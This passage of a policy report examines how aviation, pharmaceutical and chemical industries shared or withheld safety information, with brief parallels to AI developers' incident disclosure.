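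Whatever the reason, employees who work with evaluators or competitors now have cause to be more careful. If they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired, they will probably share less than the company has promised. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access and how information will be handled before an assessment begins. If the company also wrote down what its staff may say, such an agreement would protect employees as well as evaluators.

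## Aviation: incident reports protected from punishment

Fear of punishment also kept airline staff from reporting dangers until American aviation introduced protected reporting, under which people who report an incident are not punished or exposed for it. The American scheme grew out of a 1974 crash. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar one. Kolt and colleagues mention aviation's reporting practices as an example for AI developers.

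### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. It was 44 miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach without setting a minimum altitude. The captain believed this allowed him to descend straight to 1,800 feet, although the hills ahead rose almost that high. The plane hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died.

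In October another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and realised it only after landing. They told their company, which had started a scheme that January that let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, describes the company's response in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (NTSB, 1975). The company contacted the Dulles control tower, run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. It also went over the approach with several of its pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It therefore saw no need to change its procedures or recommend anything to the FAA, but it reminded its crews to check minimum altitudes before descending.

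*ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1996) identifies the airline as United and notes that the industry had no accepted way to spread such a warning. FAA staff at Dulles had heard about the problem, but TWA's pilots had not. The FAA had also known for several years that pilots and controllers understood the wording of clearances differently, and had cautioned controllers about this in December 1970. Either a message from United or a clearer rule might have saved Flight 514.

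Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. They asked the FAA for a reporting system that gave people immunity.

### How the reporting system works

The FAA announced a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so people had reason not to report to it. The FAA agreed to pay for the programme and let NASA run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

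Anyone can send a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, and more than half came from airline and air taxi pilots, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System, 2026). Controllers sent 266 and mechanics 260.

The current rules are in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021). NASA's staff first check each report for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names attached. For any other report, they stamp the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, return it as a receipt and keep no copy. They then delete everything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

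A pilot needs the receipt if the FAA learns of the event from another source, such as radar. The FAA may not use the report as evidence, but it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent, such as straying from an assigned altitude by mistake, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

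If a report reveals a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act, but cannot force it to do so. In February 2026 it sent 36 alerts, including 13 about airports and 5 about aircraft or their equipment. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, so a pilot at one airline can read about a near miss at another.

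It is hard to tell how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA's anniversary newsletter credits it with contributing to several reforms, including a 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. The 1996 newsletter said the system had saved lives "without any doubt", but the 2026 one says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. If twice as many pilots report a confusing runway sign, the sign may be causing more trouble, or pilots may have become more willing to report it.

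### Programmes that airlines run and share

Many airlines also collect reports themselves through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which lets employees report mistakes and hazards to their airline and the FAA without fear of legal or disciplinary action. At PSA Airlines, a committee from the company, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report. This gives the regulator a closer view than NASA's system does, but requires more trust. American and Delta once withdrew from the programme over concerns that pilots could still face punishment, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*.

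In a second programme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines routinely analyse data from the recorders on their planes. The data can reveal an unusually steep descent, for example, even if the crew did not notice it or chose not to mention it.

In 2007 the FAA began to pool both kinds of information in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013), a transport department audit, describes how it works. Airlines remove the names of crews and companies before sending their data to MITRE, a research organisation that manages it. A board of FAA, NASA, airline, manufacturer and union representatives decides what MITRE may study. An early MITRE study of needless or incorrect terrain warnings in Northern California helped identify other parts of the country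 with the same problem.

An airline can also compare its own record with the industry's, so competitors learn about each other's problems without learning which airline had them. By 2024, ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

### The claim of an 83% fall in risk

Supporters of cooperation often cite the record of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry founded in 1998. It grew out of a group that an airline association, Boeing and the pilots' union set up in January 1997 (Bozin, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). That year, a White House commission called for 80% fewer accidents within a decade (AVweb, *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*). CAST's members study past accidents, agree on changes that could have prevented them, and measure the results.

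*Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA) says that CAST's work reduced the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), more cautiously attributes the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The size of the fall in risk depends a lot on which years are compared. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one and a crash that kills half of them counts as a half. In CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents over 23 years add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year, so a single crash can push a year well above the average.

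In the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, the change in yearly deaths also depends on which years are compared. One person died in 1998 and three died in 2008, so those two years alone do not show a fall. Deaths averaged 102 a year from 1990 to 1998 and 16 a year from 2002 to 2008, a fall of 84%. But if the later period starts in 1999, its average is 75 and the fall is only 27%. The difference comes mostly from 2001, when 531 people died, about half of them aboard the four planes hijacked on 11 September. These figures are not adjusted for changes in the number of flights.

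Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed. Werfelman (2024) reports on a study that found the worldwide risk of dying on a passenger flight had roughly halved every decade for fifty years. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the risk was one in 350,000 in 1968–1977, one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. If risk in the United States would have halved anyway, an 83% fall removed about two thirds of the risk that would have remained. CAST may have caused some of that extra improvement, although the two measures differ and American airlines started from a better record.

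New equipment accounts for some of the progress. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly into the ground, as happened to Flight 514. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) wrote that no plane with a working modern system had ever had such an accident. CAST promoted this equipment, but the FAA also made it compulsory, so the effects of cooperation and regulation are hard to separate.

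Even if CAST caused most of the fall, this would be weak evidence for sharing near misses. CAST worked mainly from past accidents, which the government investigates and makes public anyway. ASIAS did not begin until 2007, too late to explain much of an improvement that ended in 2008.

### Whether airlines learn from each other's events

Two statistical studies examined more directly whether an airline becomes safer after other airlines have accidents or incidents. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan used data on American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to test whether an airline's later accident rate depended on its own past accidents and incidents, the variety of their causes, and the experience of other airlines. Specialist airlines, which had narrower operations, improved more when their own past events had varied causes. The researchers thought that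 varied causes led airlines to search more deeply for explanations instead of simply blaming the pilot. Generalist airlines, which had broader operations, learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied accidents and near misses separately in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Using data from 1990 to 2007, they compared each airline with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between airlines, such as the routes they fly. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

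Neither study shows that disclosure alone made airlines safer. After a major accident, the FAA may order every airline to change its equipment or training, so a competitor can improve its record without learning anything on its own. The result for near misses is less encouraging for voluntary reporting, because others are least likely to hear about a near miss that looks harmless unless someone reports it. United's response in 1974 fits this pattern, as the company left its procedures alone because the crew had landed safely and other pilots understood the chart.

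### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026), found that several organisations had held evidence of the danger for years. A helicopter that kept to its route and the permitted height could pass only about 75 feet below planes landing on one of the runways.

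ASIAS analysts later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. This was 1.6% of the airport's commercial operations. Many of these encounters may have been routine, because controllers often let pilots keep their distance by sight, but in 210 of them the aircraft were less than 600 feet apart horizontally.

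The final report shows that the count came from radar, although FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". Pilots had also sent voluntary warnings. Between February 2020 and October 2024, they filed 16,116 ASAP reports related to the airport, 85 of which described close calls between planes and helicopters. NASA's public database also contained an April 2024 report from a pilot who had flown about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned, and who asked for better separation.

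No airline or helicopter operator could see all of this evidence, as the table shows.

| Organisation | What it had | Why it did not recognise or remove the danger |
|---|---|---|
| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports, and collision alerts shared through ASIAS | It had no access to the FAA's radar data on close encounters |
| US Army | Its own near-miss database | The database held no reports from near the airport, and the Army did not take part in ASIAS |
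| ASIAS | Airlines' reports, collision alerts and access to radar data | It did not actively monitor the radar data for close encounters |
| FAA air traffic managers | Most of the data, and proposals from the airport's controllers | Their reviews missed the pattern, and they did not adopt the proposals |

The collision alerts were misleading because planes' equipment does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are landing and below 900 feet, so the most dangerous encounters produced no alert of this kind. Planes near Reagan airport recorded 13.9 alerts per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which made the airport look safer than average.

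The FAA has less of an excuse. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of them as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013 at almost the same spot as the later crash, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They later suggested marking dangerous areas on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because its charting rules used such marks only for hazards on the ground. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that people in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

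In 1974 the main gap was in passing warnings between airlines. Fifty years later the industry had many more ways to report a danger, but nobody who could close the route had to explain why it was still open. In March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts.

The NTSB's report found that helicopter crews often did not know they had triggered collision alerts in nearby planes. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning of the investigators' findings, which suggests that giving operators relevant information can change their conduct. The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events, define what counts as a close encounter, and publish a database of close encounters.

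### Confidentiality and oversight

Federal auditors had criticised ASIAS long before the collision. In 2013 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not let its own airline inspectors use the confidential data. Among inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 74% said access to national trends would improve their work. They wanted to know about problems at other airlines so they could look for the same ones at the airlines they supervised. The FAA had promised wider access by 2010, then postponed it to 2015. In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still could not see the trends, and that the FAA had no robust way to prioritise requests for analysis.

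The FAA argued that airlines had never shared this data for use in inspections. It has a point, because airlines can stop taking part, as American and Delta did with ASAP. But the auditors asked for national trends, which need not identify any airline, so the FAA could probably have provided them without giving inspectors material for a case against a particular company.

The data also had gaps. In 2013 ASIAS had flight recordings for only about 41% of airline operations, and none for some types of plane that made more than 100,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its recordings because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. According to the FAA, by September 2020 ASIAS included data from 41 airlines that together accounted for 99% of operations, but it did not necessarily have recordings of 99% of flights.

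### What the Boeing 737 MAX showed about manufacturers

These schemes collect reports and data mostly from people who fly, guide and repair planes. They reveal much less about what manufacturers learn from their own tests. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

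Boeing had seen signs of the danger in 2012. That year, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020. The pilot called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not share this with the FAA or its customers. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of the deception, US airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention the software.

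Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. The House committee found that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training.

Protected reporting could do little about this before the first crash, because most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane and managed to land, but they left important symptoms out of the plane's log. After the crash, American pilots did send NASA reports about the MAX, including complaints that its manual was inadequate. Pilots could use the scheme to report what they had experienced, but they could not report the test result because Boeing had withheld it.

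The law already required Boeing to show the FAA that the plane was safe, so a voluntary scheme for disclosing test results might not have helped if the company was willing to mislead its regulator. It might still have helped Boeing engineers who disagreed with the company's decisions, if they could report safely to someone outside the company.

Manufacturers also came under safety management rules later than airlines. Airlines already had to run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks, while the FAA (2022) was still encouraging manufacturers to adopt them voluntarily. In 2024 the FAA made the systems compulsory for major manufacturers. These companies must now give employees a confidential way to report hazards and tell other businesses about hazards those businesses could help address. They do not have to publish their test results or share them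 with competing manufacturers.

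## Pharmaceuticals: publishing the results of drug trials

Aircraft makers can still keep their test results from competitors, but drug companies must now publish many of theirs. Until the 2000s, they mostly decided which trials to publish. Outsiders can check what the companies left out by comparing the published trials with the results submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which doctors and competitors may never see. Ding's proposal to compare AI developers' public warnings with their confidential logs would work in much the same way.

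### What the journals left out

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must first register with the FDA every trial it intends to use as evidence and state how it will judge success. It must later submit the results, good or bad. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with medical journal articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

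The researchers counted a trial as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had beaten a placebo on the measure chosen in advance. Questionable trials included those where the drug failed on that measure but did well on several others.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
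| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published reports, 48 (94%) were positive. By the FDA's count, only 51% of the trials were positive.

The 11 misleading articles covered trials in which the drug had failed on the main measure, but they presented a more favourable result as if it had been the main one. Nine left out the original measure.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They measured benefit as the difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The average was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files, 0.37 using the FDA's data for only the published trials, and 0.41 using the results reported in the journals. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration, and misleading articles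 for the other 0.04. A rule that only made companies publish something about every trial would not have prevented the misleading articles.

The study could not establish whether companies had withheld bad results or journals had rejected them. In at least one case, a company's own documents show what its staff wanted.

### The lawsuit over paroxetine

A 1998 memo from SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), became public in March 2004. It discussed two trials in which the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) had done no better than placebo. The memo said it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the company had not shown the drug to work. *Trial Registration*, a commentary Rennie published that September, describes the memo and what followed.

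New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK on 2 June 2004 for hiding trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents. Fox News reported that the company had conducted at least five such studies and released one. Researchers who combined unpublished trials with published ones concluded that the risks of several similar drugs could outweigh their benefits in depressed children. The exception was fluoxetine (Prozac), made by Eli Lilly.

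On 18 June, under pressure from the lawsuit, GSK announced a public register of its trial results. In August it settled the case for $2.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* made disclosure a legal obligation. GSK had to post a summary of every study completed since late December 2000, and of older studies that could affect a doctor's judgement. It generally had ten months to post the results of a new study of a drug already on sale. Its chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years.

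Some competitors made similar promises, but they were not necessarily following GSK. The New York Times reported Merck's support for a government register on the same day that GSK announced its own register, so Merck was probably reacting to the lawsuit, or to the American Medical Association's call for a national register, which came three days earlier. Johnson & Johnson later took a similar position to Merck's.

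Lilly more plausibly acted in response to a competitor. On 3 August it promised to publish results from all phases of testing for its marketed drugs, to announce its later-stage trials when they began, and to have an outside auditor check its compliance. This went well beyond GSK's plan, which did not cover the start of trials. Lilly also stood to gain from the comparison, since fluoxetine was the only drug of its type that the FDA had approved for depressed children. Under the unravelling argument, the company with the best results should be among the first to publish. But Lilly sold antidepressants too, so the lawsuit alone would have given it a reason to act.

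At first, the companies published much less than they had promised. According to PsychiatryOnline, Lilly's new register contained 37 trials, only five of which appeared to be new to the public. By mid-December GSK had posted trials of just two drugs, neither of them paroxetine. California Healthline's *Clinical Trial Data on Few Prescription Drugs Published by Pharmaceutical Companies* summarised a January 2005 Boston Globe review, which found that an industry website for trial results listed 26 drugs and that only five of the entries included unpublished data. Merck's entry for the painkiller Vioxx, which it had withdrawn in September, left out an unpublished trial from 2000 that had found a higher risk of heart problems.

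The industry's representative replied that companies had a year to post their results. That was reasonable for a task involving thousands of old studies, and Pharmacy Times' *Drug Firms Disclosing Trial Results Through New Web Sites* (2005) reported that Roche opened its own register in April 2005. But companies had not kept earlier promises. Glaxo Wellcome, another of GSK's predecessors, had announced a register in the late 1990s and apparently abandoned it after its merger in 2000. In Britain, the industry association helped set up a voluntary register in May 2003, but only 6 of 40 companies had posted anything on it fifteen months later.

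In January 2005 trade groups from the United States, Europe and Japan announced a joint voluntary code under which their members would register trials at the start and later publish the results. The Los Angeles Times' *More Access to Drug Trial Data* reported that companies hoped to head off stricter legislation. Members of Congress had already introduced bills to make disclosure compulsory.

The first results on GSK's register came from 65 trials of its diabetes drug Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski drew partly on the register for an analysis that linked Avandia to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. Sales collapsed, and the FDA restricted the drug in 2010. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the danger. Disclosure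 let outsiders find a possible hazard that GSK had not publicised, but it also lost GSK many sales over evidence that later looked weaker. Competitors could have seen this as a reason either to publish their own results or to withhold them.

### The journals' rule

Drug companies wanted their trials published in medical journals because doctors trust a published article more than an advertisement. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which then had 11 members, announced that its member journals would publish a trial only if its organisers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began on or after 1 July 2005. Organisers of trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Update on Trials Registration*).

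The rule had force because companies had to register a trial at its start, before they knew whether the result would be good. A company that wanted to be able to publish its successes therefore also had to register the trials that would fail. It could still keep quiet about a failure, but others could now see that the trial had taken place and ask what had happened, so silence looked worse, as in Dye's model.

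Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted entries in the US government's public register before and after the deadline. Between 20 May and 11 October the total rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, and new registrations peaked sharply around 13 September. Companies more than doubled their registered treatment trials, from 2,064 to 4,734. By October all 20 of the largest drug companies by American sales were taking part.

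Several details suggest that the journals caused most of this. American law already required companies to register some trials of treatments for serious diseases, but 45% of the trials that companies added fell outside that law. The industry's own code, which also took effect on 1 July, might explain some of the companies' entries, but universities, foundations and similar organisations had not signed it, and theirs rose from 273 to 4,825. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a peak in the same month in a Japanese register, which an American lawsuit or bill would be unlikely to cause. Japanese registrations then fell and stayed low for about two and a half years, so part of the surge was a rush to register trials that were already running.

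The rule was less successful at making companies register useful information. Some entries named the treatment only as "investigational drug", so people couldn't search for all the trials of a particular product. In May the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine accused Merck, Pfizer and GSK of making a mockery of the effort, according to the Associated Press's *Federal registry finds companies improve medicine-trial disclosure*. Zarin and colleagues traced all the vague entries to those three companies and Lilly.

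| Company | Trials with no specific drug name, 20 May 2005 | Trials with no specific drug name, 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 120 of 132 | 1 of 184 |
| GSK | 53 of 104 | 48 of 232 |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 | 32 of 299 |
| Lilly | 3 of 96 | 3 of 232 |

The editor had criticised three companies, but only Merck fixed nearly all of its entries. Merck had recently faced accusations of hiding the dangers of Vioxx, which may have made it more sensitive to criticism. GSK, which had opened the first of the companies' new registers in 2004, was still withholding drug names in about a fifth of its entries on the government register.

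Companies could choose whether to state the main outcome that a trial would measure, and they differed even more on this. Without that statement, readers cannot tell whether a company later switched to a more flattering outcome. Pfizer stated the main outcome for 221 of the 224 trials it registered that summer, Novartis for 8 of 239, and Roche for none of 13. All three could see one another's entries, so they would probably have been more alike if a competitor's example were enough on its own to make a company disclose.

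### The 2007 law

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires those responsible for certain trials to post the results on the government's register within a year of collecting the main data. Some can get a delay, for instance if the FDA has not yet approved the product. A rule clarifying which trials the Act covered took effect only in 2017.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials that were due to report under the clarified rule by September 2019. Only 40.9% had reported on time, and 63.8% had reported at all. The share that reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

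After adjustment for other differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting results on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government organisations. The US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4% of its trials reported on time. Organisations that ran many trials reported on time much more often than those that ran few, perhaps because they had staff and procedures for reporting. However, trials that missed the deadline were more likely to stay unreported if a company ran them.

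The obvious explanation for the poor record is that the FDA had collected no fines from those who broke the law, although it could charge them more than $10,000 a day for each trial. The researchers estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion. In 2018 the FDA told them that its goal was "voluntary compliance", which left the law little stronger than a pledge for many organisations.

Enforcement has since become somewhat more active. On 30 March 2026, the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or incomplete. It again described its aim as voluntary compliance (FDA, 2026). *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the agency found no results for 29.6% of the trials past their deadline. This is lower than the 36% in 2019, but it does not prove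 that reporting improved, because the FDA chose its trials differently.

*FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. It adds that a company that praises a drug to investors while withholding bad results could face a securities fraud claim, which may worry its executives more than the FDA does. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

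Companies publish results more reliably when the regulator has asked for a particular study. The July 2026 RAPS article *Study* reports that companies completed the studies the FDA had requested at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, and published the great majority of the results.

### Whether the journals became more honest

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2008 study in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. To test whether these changes had reached the medical journals, they examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again considered half of them positive, and the companies published all 15 of those. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) appeared in journals with an honest account of the result, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the researchers' updated count. The exaggeration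 of the drugs' benefit, measured as effect size, fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and the two newest drugs had no hidden or misreported trials. With only four drugs, one company's conduct can change the average a great deal.

The researchers' list gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 reached a journal in some form, but six of the eight without a number did not. Registration may have made it harder for companies to hide a trial, but they probably began many of the unregistered ones before registration was normal, when they were also less used to publishing failures. Turner and colleagues think the new policies played a major part in the improvement, though they accept that lawsuits and publicity might have brought much of it anyway.

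An article can report a trial's result honestly and still have a misleading abstract, which is often the only part busy doctors read. A related analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, looked at 15 negative trials that journals had published with the negative results intact. In five of these articles, the abstract still concluded that the treatment worked.

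### AllTrials and the sharing of data

In January 2013 the physician Ben Goldacre, the charity Sense About Science, the BMJ and others launched AllTrials, a campaign to have every trial registered and its results reported, including old trials of drugs already in use. The 2007 law had left out most of those old trials.

GSK signed the campaign's petition within weeks. In May 2013 it opened a website where researchers could request anonymised data on individual patients, which lets them repeat a company's analysis. Most of its large competitors did not sign, but in July the American and European industry associations promised that their members would share such data with qualified researchers from January 2014. Several companies then joined the system GSK had started.

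This looks more like a response to GSK's example than anything in 2004 did, because competitors adopted the tool GSK had built. But Europe's drug regulator was also planning to publish the trial reports companies sent it, a policy it adopted in October 2014, and two companies, AbbVie and InterMune, had gone to court to stop it from releasing theirs. A system of requests let companies keep some control over who saw the data, so they may have preferred it regardless of what GSK did.

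The campaign later began naming those who broke the law. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an AllTrials project from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists overdue trials and the organisations responsible for them. It was still running in November 2026. The same team produced the 2019 compliance figures, so the figures are partly the work of a campaigner, but anyone can check the count because the data and software are public.

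### The Good Pharma Scorecard

Jennifer Miller and colleagues tested more directly whether a ranking could change companies' behaviour. Their Good Pharma Scorecard rates large drug companies on whether they register trials, report results and share patient data. In a 2019 study in the BMJ, they scored companies that had recently won approval for new drugs, told each company its result, and gave it a chance to improve before publication.

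At first, 25% of the companies fully met the standard for sharing data, and the median score was 63%. Companies usually fell short because they did not promise to share data by a set deadline, or did not report the number and outcome of the requests they had received. After three companies changed their policies, the share that fully met the standard rose to 33%, and the median score to 80%.

This is better evidence than most rankings offer, because the researchers gave companies specific criticism and some companies then corrected exactly those faults. As with the Stanford index of AI companies, though, there was no comparison group that received no feedback, and a company might already have been planning a change. The improvement was also in written policies, which a company can amend much faster than it can prepare old data for release. Reporting still had large gaps, with the results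 of every trial in patients available within six months of approval for only 42% of the drugs.

The study also can't show whether a company made changes to match its competitors or to avoid a bad score, because either motive could have led to the same changes.

### What competitors do with bad results

The evidence so far concerns whether companies copied one another's disclosure, but companies can also use a competitor's results to decide which of their own drugs to keep developing.

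When a drug fails in a trial, a competitor has a reason to stop developing its own drug, which may fail in the same way, but also a reason to continue, because it will have the market to itself if its drug succeeds. Suppose it would cost a company 30 to finish developing a drug that has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 80 if the company has to share the market and 120 if it doesn't. Before the competitor's result is known, the project is worth 40 on average, so the company should continue. If the competitor's drug was very similar and its failure lowers the chance of success to 20%, the project is worth only 24, and the company should stop. If the failed drug worked in a different way, the chance stays at 50%. The project is then worth 60, and the company has more reason to continue than before.

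In *Trials and Terminations*, Joshua Krieger (2021) examined which of these effects was stronger by comparing companies' decisions to drop their own projects before and after news that a competitor had abandoned one. Overall, companies responded more to what the failure taught them about the technology than to the weaker competition. They responded most when the competitor's drug was for the same market and used the same technology, becoming more than twice as likely to end their own project.

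This response by competitors clearly benefits patients, who are spared trials of drugs that probably won't work. But companies may give up too easily. The fall in medical device innovation that Kao and Cunningham found could reflect either sensible caution or lost opportunities.

Companies sometimes keep developing a drug even after a very similar one has failed, especially if they think they know what went wrong. In December 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol. Philip Barter and colleagues published results in 2007 showing that, among about 15,000 patients, 93 of those who took the drug died, compared with 59 of the others. The drug also raised blood pressure, which suggested that the harm might have come from a side effect specific to torcetrapib.

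Merck and Roche kept developing drugs aimed at the same target. Pfizer's results had given Merck a specific fault to check for, much as OpenAI's incident report did for Anthropic. Merck first tested its version, anacetrapib, for torcetrapib's side effects in about 1,600 patients. It found no rise in blood pressure and went on to a trial of about 30,000 patients. The approach had other problems too. Roche gave up in 2012, when its drug proved to have no benefit. Merck's drug reduced heart attacks slightly, but in 2017 the company decided not to seek approval.

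The FDA now publishes the letters in which it declines to approve a drug, including letters about drugs that are still unapproved. RAPS's *Expert* reported in June 2026 that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, thinks this breaches the agency's own regulations. If the practice continues, companies will be able to learn from the FDA's reasons for rejecting a competitor's drug, and will depend less on what the competitor chooses to reveal.

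## Chemicals: industry pledges, test programmes and shared secrecy

In the early 1970s, chemical companies shared animal results linking vinyl chloride to cancer with one another before they told the government, and had agreed in writing to keep the results confidential. The industry later turned to public pledges and voluntary test programmes. Outsiders can check how well some of these worked because American law requires plants to report the toxic chemicals they release.

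### The vinyl chloride agreement

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, the plastic in many pipes, floors and packages. In 1954 the American industry's trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, in effect set the workplace air limit at 500 parts per million (ppm). Five years later V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, told his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that this level would cause "rather appreciable injury" to people who breathed it all day. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass and colleagues, 2005) reports that he asked Goodrich to keep the opinion in confidence. Dow published animal results in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended a limit of 50 ppm, but the official limit did not change.

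Companies also shared information about a painful disease that destroyed bone in workers' fingers. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, describes a private meeting in June 1966 where company medical staff learned that 1% of workers in PVC plants had the disease, and 6% of those who cleaned the vats. In 1969, university researchers working for the association recommended enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. An association committee voted seven to three against accepting their report as written.

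In May 1970 an Italian doctor, P. L. Viola, reported tumours in rats that had breathed vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm, a far higher concentration than workers breathed. European manufacturers then helped pay for a larger study by Cesare Maltoni near Bologna. By late 1972 Maltoni had found cancers in animals exposed to 250 ppm, half the American workplace limit.

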